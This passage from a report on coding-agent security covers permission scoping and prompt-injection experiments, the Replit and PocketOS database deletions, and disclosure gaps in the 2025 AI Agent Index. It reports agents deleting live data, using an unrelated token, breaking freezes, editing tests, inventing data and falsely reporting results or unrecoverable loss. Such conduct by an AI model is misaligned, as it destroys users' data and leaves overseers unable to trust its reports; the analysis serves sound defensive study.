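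Each permission pairs a type of action *e* (reading, writing or executing) with a test *φ* on the action's arguments. The harness runs a proposed call to tool *t* with arguments **a** only if the agent holds a permission for which *t* performs an action of type *e* and *φ*(**a**) is true. For example, *φ* might be true only for files in the folder `src`.

A coordinating agent then divides the work. One agent runs the tests but can't edit source files, and another edits them. If hostile test output tells the first agent to replace a signing key in the source code, the harness blocks the edit. A single policy for the whole task couldn't do this, because it would have to allow source file edits for the repair.

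In the experiment, agents repaired five small Python projects. The researchers planted instructions in five places, such as source comments and test output, and ran each combination three times.

| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Standard list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
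| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| Separate permissions for each agent (CapScope) | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The standard list barely helped because the injected actions looked like ordinary project work. All three attacks that got past CapScope came through an instruction file that the coordinating agent loads automatically. Part of the extra time came from agents repeating refused requests, and five runs hit the 15-minute limit.

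The results for the build-repair agent are encouraging, but they come from one model and very small repairs. The injected actions could be separated from the real work because none of them was necessary for the repair. CapScope can't stop sabotage in a file that the agent has to fix, and it needs a sandbox to contain the tests.

### Permissions that outlast the step that needed them

An agent often needs a permission for only part of a task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent adding a timeout setting to a program. The agent starts in `src/api.py` and later has to change `src/serialization.py` as well. Once the tests pass, it no longer needs the second file, but an ordinary list of permitted files lets it keep editing that file until the whole task ends. Anything that misleads the agent in that time can exploit the leftover access.

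Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, makes such permissions temporary. The operator first writes a contract that lists what the agent can use at the start, what it may ask for later, which events end each permission and what it may never do. A temporary permission then goes through four stages:

1. **Request:** The agent asks to use `src/serialization.py`. PORTICO checks the request against the contract and ignores any argument the model makes for it.
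2. **Grant:** If the contract allows the request, PORTICO creates a handle, a temporary reference tied to that file and to particular actions.
3. **Invoke:** The agent reads and edits the file through the handle.
4. **Revoke:** When the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's available tools and rejects any later attempt to use it.

The event that ends a permission has to come from a trusted source, such as a test process that PORTICO started. A statement by the model that it has finished doesn't count. The agent may remember a file's name after the permission ends, but it needs a new grant to open the file.

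The build-repair agent could lose access to the package registry once installation finishes. It could get permission to push when the tests pass and lose it after one push. The operator would have to remember that hostile code in the repository might affect whether the tests pass.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical version that never revokes permissions. Both completed the task in all ten runs. Afterwards, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts to reuse an expired permission. It also blocked every attempt in six further cases involving forbidden writes. The version without revocation allowed all of these attempts.

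These tests show that revocation works as designed. They don't measure how often an agent would misuse a leftover permission in practice, because the version without revocation was certain to allow the reuse. In another six cases, a live model received a hostile instruction to reuse its expired permission. The outcome was the same, but Santos-Grueiro doesn't present this as an estimate of how often such attacks succeed.

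Restricting permissions also reduced the number of tasks agents completed. In 185 runs of coding tasks that often needed extra files, agents completed 180 (97%) with a fixed list of permitted tools and 161 (87%) with PORTICO. When PORTICO granted only the initial permissions and agents could not request more, the success rate fell to 21%.

Separate tests on real Python projects isolate the effect of revocation on task completion more directly. Agents completed 31 of 42 tasks with revocation and all 42 without it. Some contracts ended a permission too early or gave the agent no way to get it back, and sometimes the agent didn't ask for it back. PORTICO recorded no forbidden actions in these runs, but the contract also defined what counted as forbidden, so a mistake in the contract wouldn't have appeared as a violation.

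### How much unnecessary access defences leave open

Benchmarks usually report whether an attack succeeded and whether the agent finished its task. These measures don't show what else a defence would have allowed the agent to do. Sharma and colleagues built Ajar to test this. It goes through AgentDojo's tasks step by step and presents each defence with tool calls that the task doesn't need, such as changing the wrong standing payment.

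Ajar gives each unnecessary call *c* a weight *w*(*c*) for the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read of the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. Its main score, over-privilege leakage, is the weighted share of unnecessary calls that the defence allows:

leakage = (sum of *w*(*c*) over the unnecessary calls allowed) ÷ (sum of *w*(*c*) over all unnecessary calls)

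A defence that blocks everything would score zero, the best possible result, so Ajar also measures the share of necessary calls that each defence allows. The table gives results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions or writing the policies. The last two rows are reference points, not real defences.

| Defence | Leakage | Necessary calls allowed | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
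| Permission Assistant (a model judges each call) | 0.081 | 96.1% | 85.6% → 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 70.0% | 86.6% → 64.9% |
| Progent (a policy that changes during the task) | 0.103 | 90.2% | 87.6% → 87.6% |
| AC4A (a policy fixed at the start) | 0.111 | 71.5% | 85.6% → 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 0.301 | Not scored | 92.4% → 89.0% |
| List of necessary tools, with any arguments | 0.355 | 100% | Not run |
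| List of necessary tools with exact arguments | 0.002 | 91% | Not run |

Progent and AC4A leave almost the same amount of access open, yet agents complete 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent. Blocking more legitimate work therefore doesn't necessarily improve security. CaMeL's leakage is low partly because it blocks legitimate work. It refused 41.5% of a separate group of calls that the agent was entitled to make but didn't strictly need at that point.

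Progent's results also support limiting how long permissions last. Progent rewrites its policy as tool results arrive, for example by narrowing access to the item the agent has just read. When Sharma and colleagues turned off these updates, leakage rose from 0.103 to 0.160, while the share of necessary calls allowed hardly changed.

Auto mode's leakage score is not comparable with the miss rates that Anthropic and others have measured. Auto mode's classifier looks for dangerous actions, whereas Ajar also penalises a defence for allowing harmless actions that the task didn't require. Sharma and colleagues could test auto mode only on calls that Claude Code agreed to propose, about 89% of the full set. Even so, it allowed all the calls in 74 of the 581 attacks they could check, compared with 16 of 609 for CaMeL. An attack would still succeed only if the agent proposed those calls.

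The order of the first four defences is uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap, and repeated runs of the same defence gave somewhat different scores. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of the labels that mark a call as necessary or unnecessary. The rest depend on Ajar's rules, which may wrongly count a reasonable alternative way of doing the task as excess access. AgentDojo also has no coding tasks, so an operator can't use these scores to predict how a defence would perform on software repairs.

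### Who writes the policies

Someone has to decide what the agent may do and update that decision when the work changes. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and that frequent questions tire them. Willison finds this worrying because, after two decades in application security, he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system for managing cloud permissions.

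Operators will probably also loosen policies that get in their way, as many Claude Code users have done with approval prompts. They have a strong reason to if a defence refuses as much legitimate work as CaMeL did in Ajar. If an operator allows everything at CaMeL's final check, untrusted text still can't rewrite the plan, but CaMeL no longer protects against a wrong address or a leaked file.

Models can write much of the policy instead. In the CapScope experiment, only two of the 75 repairs failed because the generated permissions were too narrow. But AC4A also has a model write its policies, and agents' task completion rate fell by 35 percentage points when they used it. Ajar's list of exact arguments shows that a precise policy can block almost all unnecessary access while allowing most of the necessary calls, but Sharma and colleagues built the list from the benchmark's answers, which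 an operator doesn't have.

Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long PORTICO's contracts take to write or whether different people would write similar ones. But eight templates reproduced 35 of 36 contract structures they hadn't been designed around, so at least some of the writing is repetitive.

Writing a policy by hand is easiest to justify for an agent that does the same job many times. A developer who gives an agent a different task every hour won't write one for each task, so a model-written policy or a sandbox is more realistic. The build-repair agent's operator can write one policy, test it on past repairs and reuse it. The operator should keep that policy outside the repository and require a second person to approve any change to it. Otherwise, someone under pressure to fix a failed build may give the agent broad access and forget to revoke it.

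## The Replit database deletion: damage without an attacker, and false reports

Replit supplies a coding agent and hosts the apps people build with it. In July 2025 a user told the agent to stop making changes, but nothing enforced that instruction, and the agent deleted his live database. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't get the data back. There was no attacker, and the agent used only access that Replit had given it.

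### What happened in July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run business-software companies. He spent about nine days building an app by describing what he wanted to the agent, and posted about it as he went. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows his posts:

- On 18 July, Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and reports, and had misreported a unit test, an automatic check on a small piece of code. He then found that his database was gone.
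- On 19 July, he wrote that the agent had ruled out a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) because it had destroyed every version of the database. A rollback worked all the same.
- On 20 July, he tried to freeze changes again, and the agent broke the freeze within seconds.

The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data (the data behind the live app) and wrote that this "should never be possible". NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

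The Stack (2025) points out that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't check how he worded the freeze. He said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. In SaaStr's own account, the warnings were about the freeze, but The Register quotes the remark in a passage about a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created.

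| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Lemkin's posts and Masad's confirmation |
| Tests and the live app used the same database | SaaStr's account, and the separation Replit then introduced |
| The agent made changes during a freeze | Lemkin's posts; Masad acknowledged complaints about freezes in general terms |
| Recovery was impossible | Only the agent's statement, which was false |
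| The agent "panicked" when queries returned nothing | Only the agent's statement |
| The agent invented data to hide its errors | Lemkin reported the invented data; the motive is his interpretation |

### The agent's account of itself

Fortune reported that the agent had admitted to panicking, and SaaStr later gave panic as the reason for the deletion. The agent produced that explanation afterwards, in reply to Lemkin's questions. A model answers a question about its past behaviour like any other prompt, by generating text that fits the conversation so far. It has no separate record of why it proposed a command. "Panic" fits a conversation with a missing database and an angry user, regardless of what led to the deletion.

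The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", though the project was about nine days old. Masad, quoted by TechTarget, suggested that the agent made the false statement about recovery because it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". That could explain why the agent didn't have the right answer, but not why it gave a definite wrong one.

The agent's claim that it panicked is a poor guide to what needs fixing. Replit should look for a calmer model if panic caused the deletion, but a calmer model would probably do the same thing eventually if the underlying problem was that the agent could write to live data during tests.

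### What Replit could have told Lemkin

Lemkin would have benefited most from knowing that the agent's tests and the live app shared one database. SaaStr writes that the team never imagined they did. A user who knows this can keep real customer records out of the app until it's finished, or keep a copy elsewhere. Replit needed no research to disclose this, because it had designed the system that way.

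It's less clear that Lemkin would have acted on the information. He resumed using Replit on 19 July and continued even after the agent broke the second freeze. But by then he knew that rollback worked, and he was partly testing the product, so his behavior is weak evidence of how an ordinary business would react.

Replit could also have told him that the agent might not obey a freeze typed into the chat. This would have helped less, because the product had no read-only mode, and the only reliable way to freeze changes was to stop using the agent.

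The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide had already described a rollback that also reversed database changes. Lemkin believed the agent instead. However, the guide said the rollback affected the "development environment", so a reader who assumed that live data was stored separately could have concluded that a rollback wouldn't restore it. The rollback probably restored the live data only because it shared a database with the development environment.

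Lemkin doubts that a general warning would have prevented the deletion. He told Fortune that if he had known how unreliable the agent's statements were, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged what it told him about the database. In his case, the warning would have shortened the crisis, but he needed to know about the shared database to avoid it.

### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

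The AI Incident Database dates the deletion at PocketOS to 24 April 2026. Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, used a token from an unrelated file to delete a storage volume at Railway. PocketOS and Railway have both published the command, so the basic facts don't depend on the agent's account.

Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS makes software for car-rental firms, and the next morning those firms couldn't see the bookings of arriving customers. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

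PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. Crane writes that Railway did not warn PocketOS that the token could also delete volumes, and that PocketOS would never have stored it if anyone there had known. He had a reason to blame Railway, but the second claim is plausible because deleting a stored token takes almost no effort.

Railway partly agrees. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab concedes that the token gave access to everything in the account and that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. But he also lists narrower tokens, including some limited to a single project or environment, whereas Crane wrote that Railway had no such limits. If Abdelwahab is right, Crane didn't know he could have a narrower token, even though he had a strong reason to want one.

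Crane also had trouble finding out whether he could recover the data:

- Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but Crane calls this fact "buried".
- A deletion through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, while the same deletion through its programming interface took effect at once.
- Railway kept separate copies offsite in case of disasters. Even so, more than 30 hours after the deletion it couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

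Tom's Hardware reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to its API and to the deletion of backups. Its staff didn't have an answer for PocketOS about recovery, whereas the Replit agent gave its user a wrong one.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane treats this reply as testimony. Part of it can be checked, since the harness's log should record whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before deleting the volume, but no log can confirm that the agent "guessed".

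The confession also overstates the case against the agent. The system rule it quotes forbids destructive git commands, and the call to Railway wasn't a git command. A reader who believes the confession might think that Cursor had a clear rule against deleting databases, and that the only problem was that the agent disobeyed it.

### Instructions and enforced rules

Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence for this. It collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, which date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products.

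In 56 of the reports, the agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. Some agents still had the instruction and ignored it, while others had lost it when the harness shortened a long conversation. A better model might reduce the first kind of failure but not the second, because the instruction no longer reaches the model.

Software can enforce a rule without relying on the model's memory, but the rule has to cover every way the agent could get the same result. In 77 reports, a limit on the agent's built-in file tools didn't apply to its shell. An enforced mode can also have bugs. In a December 2025 case that Crane cites, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent ran more commands. A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from making changes.

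Another Cursor user in Zhong and colleagues' collection turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

After the July deletion, Replit replaced a request with an enforced rule. It began giving apps separate development and production databases, at first in a test version, as Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports. Replit's *Production databases*, the current documentation, states that the agent can't modify the production database and reads it only through a read-only copy. This would have prevented the deletion Lemkin suffered, but it leaves some gaps:

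- When a user publishes a new version, the changes the agent made to the structure of the development database also reach the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so the protection depends on the user's attention.
- If the agent has renamed a column, the user has to confirm the new name during publishing. Otherwise the live data in that column is lost.
- An app can use a database from another company, with its login details stored in the project. Replit's rule concerns its own production database and wouldn't obviously protect that one.

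Copying an app used to leave the original and the copy, and their published versions, connected to one database. Some older apps kept sharing data this way until Replit shut down the shared databases on 8 June 2026, nearly 11 months after Lemkin's loss.

### How often agents give false reports

Zhong and colleagues also recorded how agents reacted to harm they had caused. Where the reaction is known, 68% carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% gave a false account. The false accounts included invented test results, made-up recovery steps, and claims to have fixed bugs that were still there.

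Operators can't use these percentages to estimate how often an agent will give a false report in ordinary use. The collection consists of public complaints and security findings, so it leaves out sessions where nothing went wrong and false claims that nobody checked. Zhong and colleagues use the word "lies" for the 11%, but their evidence shows only that the statements were false. They labelled the first 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label the whole set and reviewed its work.

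For record-keeping, the 68% is more important than the 11%. An agent sees the text a command prints, which may not cover everything the command did. In one report, the agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Training a model to be more honest wouldn't prevent this kind of error, because the model may honestly report everything it has seen and still be wrong.

Operators therefore need records that come from outside the model and that the agent can't change, such as the harness's log of commands or the database's log of deletions. Git's history doesn't meet this condition, because git stores it in an ordinary folder that an agent may be able to delete or overwrite. It also leaves out any files that git is configured to ignore, which often include the sensitive ones.

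For the build-repair agent, the operator should have a separate build server run the tests and record the results, instead of relying on the agent's message that they passed. Tests can also pass while the code is still broken. Several of the reports describe agents that changed what a test expected instead of fixing the code, so the operator should check whether the agent has edited the tests.

### Undoing a command that fails

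In 40% of the harmful cases where Zhong and colleagues know the outcome, the user could not fully recover the data. Snapshots, saved copies of a system's state, are meant to reduce such losses.

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes either takes effect completely or not at all. Yan's sandbox handles each command like this:

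1. It compares the command with a policy. Read-only commands run immediately, and commands on a list of destructive ones never run.
2. Before any other command, it copies the project folder.
3. It runs the command and looks at the exit code, a number that programs return to signal success or failure.
4. If the code signals failure, it restores the copy. If the code signals success, it keeps the changes and discards the copy.

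In Yan's notation, a command *C* makes a change Δ to the current state *S*. The next state is *S* + Δ if the command succeeds and *S* if it fails. This prevents an installation that stops halfway from leaving the project broken. But a command that deletes the wrong files also counts as a success, so the sandbox keeps the deletion and throws away the copy that could have reversed it. Both the Replit and PocketOS deletions succeeded in this sense.

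Yan reports that the sandbox intercepted 100% of high-risk commands. All 20 attempts used commands already on the forbidden list, so the result shows that the list works but not that the sandbox can detect dangerous commands missing from it. Even if the 20 had been a random sample of dangerous commands, the true miss rate could be as high as about 14%. The agent ran on a model with only about 26 million parameters, so its behaviour reveals little about the agents that companies use.

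The reported overhead is also doubtful. Yan gives it as 14.5%, but the measured installation time rose from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, an increase of 39%. Most of the extra time went into copying a 250-megabyte project, so a larger project would take longer.

### Holding changes until someone reviews them

Zhong and colleagues' own system, YoloFS, keeps successful changes reversible too. It is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, and it sits between the agent and the real files:

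1. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the files as if the change had happened.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
3. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and applies or discards them. The agent can't do either.

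YoloFS also asks the user before a command reads from sensitive places such as the home directory, because a program that has read a password still has it after a rollback. Its log keeps changes that the agent has abandoned, whereas in some older systems a rollback erases everything after the restored snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong.

In the main test, Claude Code worked on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. One formatting tool, for example, also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, for instance treating a deployment script's deletion of the source folder as part of deployment. YoloFS still held these changes for review, so the original files were intact.

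The result is promising, but 11 tasks are very few, and each project had only 10 to 41 lines of code. Zhong and colleagues kept the projects small to make unexpected effects easier for the agent to detect. In a large project, a harmful deletion might be one of several hundred changes. In the three missed cases, a person would have to notice the problem in the final review, and the study didn't test whether people would.

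On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about equally often with YoloFS (99%) and without it (98%), but YoloFS reduced the average number of questions to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. The test program always answered "allow", so the test measured how often people would be interrupted, not how well they would decide.

### Effects that a rollback can't reach

Like Caper, these two systems cannot undo changes on another company's servers, so neither could have reversed the PocketOS deletion. Only Railway could do that. Lemkin's rollback likewise worked because Replit's service kept the history of his database. Neon, which supplied the databases, explains that Replit could recreate a database as it stood at an earlier checkpoint.

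Operators need to find out what each outside service can restore, and this may change. According to Replit's current guide, *Data recovery*, rolling back to a checkpoint never affects production data. A user in Lemkin's position today would need a separate tool, which by default can restore the production database to any second in the past seven days. Users can shorten that period or switch the tool off. Rolling back to a checkpoint also resets the agent's memory to that point, so anyone who wants to investigate should save a copy of the conversation first.

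Restoring a database also removes every legitimate change made since the chosen moment. Replit warns that after a restore, users can go back to an earlier point but not forward to a later one. If the build-repair agent reset the customers' database at noon and nobody noticed until evening, restoring the noon copy would lose the afternoon's orders unless someone saved them first.

Yan suggests handling actions outside the filesystem with compensating transactions, which are further actions that reverse the effects of earlier ones. If an agent starts a cloud server and a later step fails, the system would shut the server down. Yan hasn't built this, and some actions can't be reversed this way. An agent can't unsend an email, and cancelling a leaked password doesn't retrieve data that a thief has already copied. If the build-repair agent published a faulty release, the operator could withdraw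 it and publish a corrected version, but customers who had already installed the faulty release would have to update.

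## What agent developers publish: the 2025 AI Agent Index

Lemkin didn't know that his tests and his live app shared a database, and PocketOS didn't know what its stored token could delete, though the supplier knew in both cases. The 2025 AI Agent Index surveys what the makers of 30 prominent AI agents publish about their products, including how they contain and test them. It found no public information for more than half of its safety questions.

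The 2025 AI Agent Index is good evidence that developers publish little about safety, but it's a poor guide to which agents are safe, because the researchers recorded whether a developer had published something without testing whether it was true. Even the most complete entry, for Claude Code, leaves out much of what an operator would need.

### How the researchers built the Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that work with little oversight, plan over several steps, change things outside the conversation and handle varied tasks. Each product also had to be publicly available, usable off the shelf and not restricted to one field of work. Either the product or its developer had to be prominent, for example with a company valuation of at least $1 billion. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the researchers started with 95 candidates.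 They kept 12 chat agents (including Claude Code and Codex), five browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms, on which businesses build their own agents.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total. Each person covered particular fields across all 30 agents, which helped keep the judgments consistent, and a colleague reviewed every entry. Eight of the fields concern safety:

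- guardrails against harmful actions
- sandboxing and containment
- the types of risk the developer evaluated
- internal safety evaluations and their results
- testing by third parties
- benchmark scores
- programmes for reporting vulnerabilities
- known incidents

The 2025 AI Agent Index uses only public information, such as documentation, published papers and what the researchers could see in a product's interface. The researchers ran no experiments, and for open-source agents they read the documentation but not the code. "None found" means they found no public information about a safeguard or test, which may still exist. The entries are current as of 31 December 2025.

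On 12 December 2025 the researchers sent each company its draft entry and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% responded, and only four of 30 gave substantive comments. The other companies may have had no objections or may not have read the draft over the holidays, so their silence doesn't confirm that the entries are right.

### What was missing

Of the 240 safety fields, 135 (56%) had no public information. The share was 66% for enterprise platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Some of the gaps matter directly to an operator:

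- Developers documented a sandbox or virtual machine for only nine of the 30 agents.
- For 25 agents, they disclosed no internal safety results.
- For 23 agents, there was no information about third-party testing.
- Only four agents had a system card of their own, a document that describes a system's properties and risks.

Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Moonshot AI and Manus had information in just one.

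An empty field could mean that a developer ran tests and kept the results private, or that it never ran any. Anthropic told NIST that good testing tools are lacking, which may also explain some of the gaps.

That can't be the whole explanation, because developers could describe a sandbox without testing anything. Staufer and colleagues also note that developers published capability scores for nine agents, often without matching safety results. They call this a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general principles but choose which evidence to release.

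The Index can't show whether disclosure is improving. In the first edition, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found a formal safety policy for 19.4% of agents and external safety evaluations for fewer than 10%. But that edition covered 67 agents, including many from universities, and the researchers kept only nine of its fields unchanged for the 2025 Index.

### Why a card for a model doesn't describe the agent

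According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI developers commonly release a new model with a card that gives the results of pre-release tests and basic details about training and limitations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that people use "model card" and "system card" for much the same documents, although strictly a model card covers only the model.

Most agent developers build on someone else's model. Almost all the agents in the Index use a model from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so an operator can usually find a card for the model. But that card can't describe the tools, memory, approval rules and sandbox that the agent's developer adds. Staufer argues in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that behaviour critical to safety comes from these parts as well as from the model, and that few developers share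 evaluations of these parts.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* supports this argument. It found that similar-sounding file limits had very different effects in Codex CLI and Claude Code even though both ran the same model, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the model card.

A card for an agent would need different contents. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted "agent cards" that list an agent's owner, the tools and services it connects to, how independently it works, and evidence that it has only the privileges it needs. The vendor could fill in part of this card for the build-repair agent, but only the operator knows that the environment also contains a deployment token, so the operator would have to complete the card and update it whenever the agent's access changed.

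It isn't always clear whether a card is about the agent. Staufer and colleagues count four agent-specific cards, for ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the paper, they count only those for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

### What the entries contain

The individual entries help explain that disagreement. The table summarises five safety fields from the AI Agent Index's pages on *Claude Code*, *Codex*, *Copilot Agents* and *Agentforce*.

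| Field | Claude Code | Codex | Microsoft's Copilot agents | Salesforce's Agentforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | File and network limits on shell commands | Operating-system sandbox, on by default | None found | None found |
| Internal safety evaluations | Card for the model Opus 4.5 | Addendum to a system card, for Codex | Microsoft reports testing; some findings aren't on the public page | None found |
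| Third-party testing | A tool-use benchmark in the Opus 4.5 card | Tests by the security firm Irregular | Penetration tests of Microsoft 365 Copilot | None found |
| Vulnerability reporting | Yes | None found | Yes | Yes |
| Known incidents | An espionage campaign that used AI | None found | One published vulnerability | None found |

Claude Code's record is complete, but four of its eight fields rely on the Opus 4.5 card (the risks Anthropic evaluated, the internal results, the outside testing and the benchmark scores). Under the Index's own guide, evaluations of a model alone don't count as evaluations of an agent unless the context justifies it. The card has a section on misuse of agents, so it's more relevant than a test of chat answers. But it covers only one model, and Claude Code users can choose other Claude models.

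Codex has its own document, and its evaluations include data destruction, which an operator would care about. Irregular tested Codex on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, simulated network attacks and evasion. These tests mainly measure how much damage someone could do to others with Codex. The build-repair agent's operator also needs to know how often a stranger's issue report could make the agent harm the company that runs it, which an outside test of hacking ability doesn't measure.

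The sandboxing field for Claude Code repeats Anthropic's description of a sandbox that reduces prompts "while maintaining security" but omits all the limitations that Anthropic had already published. Its claim that Claude Code can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders is false for commands that run outside the sandbox. The guardrails field lists confirmations before purchases, which probably come from a description of Anthropic's browser agent.

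An operator who compared products by counting filled fields in the Index would give Anthropic full credit for its sandbox without learning that it was off by default. The same count would credit inaccurate promises as much as accurate ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, argues that a company's account of its own transparency doesn't verify the claims in it, and calls for standards that outsiders score and machines can check. The Index provides outside scoring, but only of whether information exists. Checking whether the information is accurate still requires testing the product, as *HarnessSecurity-Bench* did.

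### A coding agent outside the Index: GitHub's firewall

The researchers considered Cursor, Cline, Replit's agent and GitHub's Copilot agent but included none of them in the final 30, so the Index has no entry for the agents that deleted Lemkin's and PocketOS's data. The four were probably left out because the Index excludes products for a single field of work, such as coding. Claude Code and Codex did qualify, but both are unusually well documented, so their entries don't show what developers of coding tools typically publish.

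GitHub's documentation for its Copilot coding agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, is a good example of what the Index misses. The agent works on GitHub's servers, and a firewall restricts its internet access by default. GitHub lists three limitations:

- The firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its shell tool. Model Context Protocol servers and the operator's setup steps run outside it.
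- It works only inside the GitHub Actions environment.
- A sophisticated attack may get around it and send data out.

GitHub concludes that the firewall "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution". This warning is more useful to an operator than a statement that the agent runs in a sandbox. For example, it gives the build-repair agent's operator a reason to keep secrets out of the setup steps, which are as exposed here as in Codex cloud.

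According to the same page, the firewall always lets Copilot connect to the hosts it needs for working with GitHub, and a recommended list adds package registries, container registries and other common sources. The build-repair agent could therefore install most packages without changes to the settings, but data could still leak through an approved host, as it can in Claude Code and Codex.

When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it. This gives the reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent reports. An unexpected address might mean that an injected instruction worked, or that a harmless package needs another server. A leak through an approved host wouldn't trigger a warning, since the firewall wouldn't block it.

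GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced the firewall settings and these warnings in July, more than five months before the Index's cutoff. An entry for Copilot could have recorded this information under sandboxing, but the field would have counted as filled even if GitHub had not explained the exceptions.

In April 2026, GitHub introduced organisation-wide firewall controls for its Copilot cloud agent (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). By default, each project still has its own setting for turning the firewall on or off, and its administrators can approve extra hosts. A company that wants one strict policy has to change both defaults. Otherwise, someone fixing a failed build could switch the firewall off.

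GitHub publishes less about how well these measures work. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* says that GitHub tests the agent with simulated attacks and that users must check its output. A researcher could record the statement about testing as evidence of internal testing, but it doesn't give operators a miss rate or identify which attacks succeeded.

### Certifications and customer settings

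Enterprise vendors tend to offer other assurances, such as security certifications and data controls. Of the five fields in the table, Salesforce had public information only for its vulnerability programme, but it lists certifications that include SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP High. SOC 2 is an outside auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data, ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security, and FedRAMP is the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. Salesforce also gives customers tools to control their agents' data. MarTech's *Salesforce announces initiatives to bring trust and governance to AI agents* reports that the company presents these tools as a foundation for trusted and secure AI.

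There is a reasonable case for this approach because customers decide which records an agent can read and which actions need approval, so the vendor can't test every agent they might build. An outside auditor may also be more credible than a vendor reporting its own tests. HubSpot's agents, for instance, work mostly with a company's internal databases and tools, which limits the harm they can do elsewhere, and their actions require approval by default.

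Detailed test results could also help attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this the transparency-security trade-off, and private disclosure is one way to manage it. Microsoft keeps the findings of some tests off its public page and refers readers to its Service Trust Portal. The Index can't count information that a vendor shares only with customers. A large corporate customer may therefore know much more about an agent than its entry suggests, but a developer choosing a product before signing a contract probably won't.

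But a certificate for the company doesn't show how its agent behaves. It may be good evidence that the vendor stores a customer's deployment token safely, but it isn't evidence of whether the agent would use that token after reading a hostile issue report. The AI Agent Index's *AI Agents* entry for ServiceNow describes the company's certifications as a general list that is "not agent specific".

Customers need to know the risks to choose their security settings well. ServiceNow customers can decide who may start an agent and which data it can read. The entry also cites research by the security company AppOmni on how ServiceNow's agents can discover one another, which adds a risk of prompt injection under some conditions. A customer who hasn't heard of this risk has little reason to restrict which agents can work together.

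Vendors can't test every customer's configuration, but they can test the one they ship and publish the results. They can also state what each setting doesn't cover, as GitHub does for its firewall. Certifications and settings would then complement information about the agent instead of replacing it, as they often do now. When they replace it, customers are responsible for configuring a product without knowing its failure rate.

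### Corrections and later evidence

The AI Agent Index still lists 2025 as its latest edition, but the researchers have revised some of its figures. In February 2026 the University of Cambridge reported that 198 of the 1,350 fields had no public information, and the current figure is 227. The number of agents with known incidents or security concerns has risen from five to eight. These changes don't alter the main finding, but they are a reason not to read much into small differences between products.

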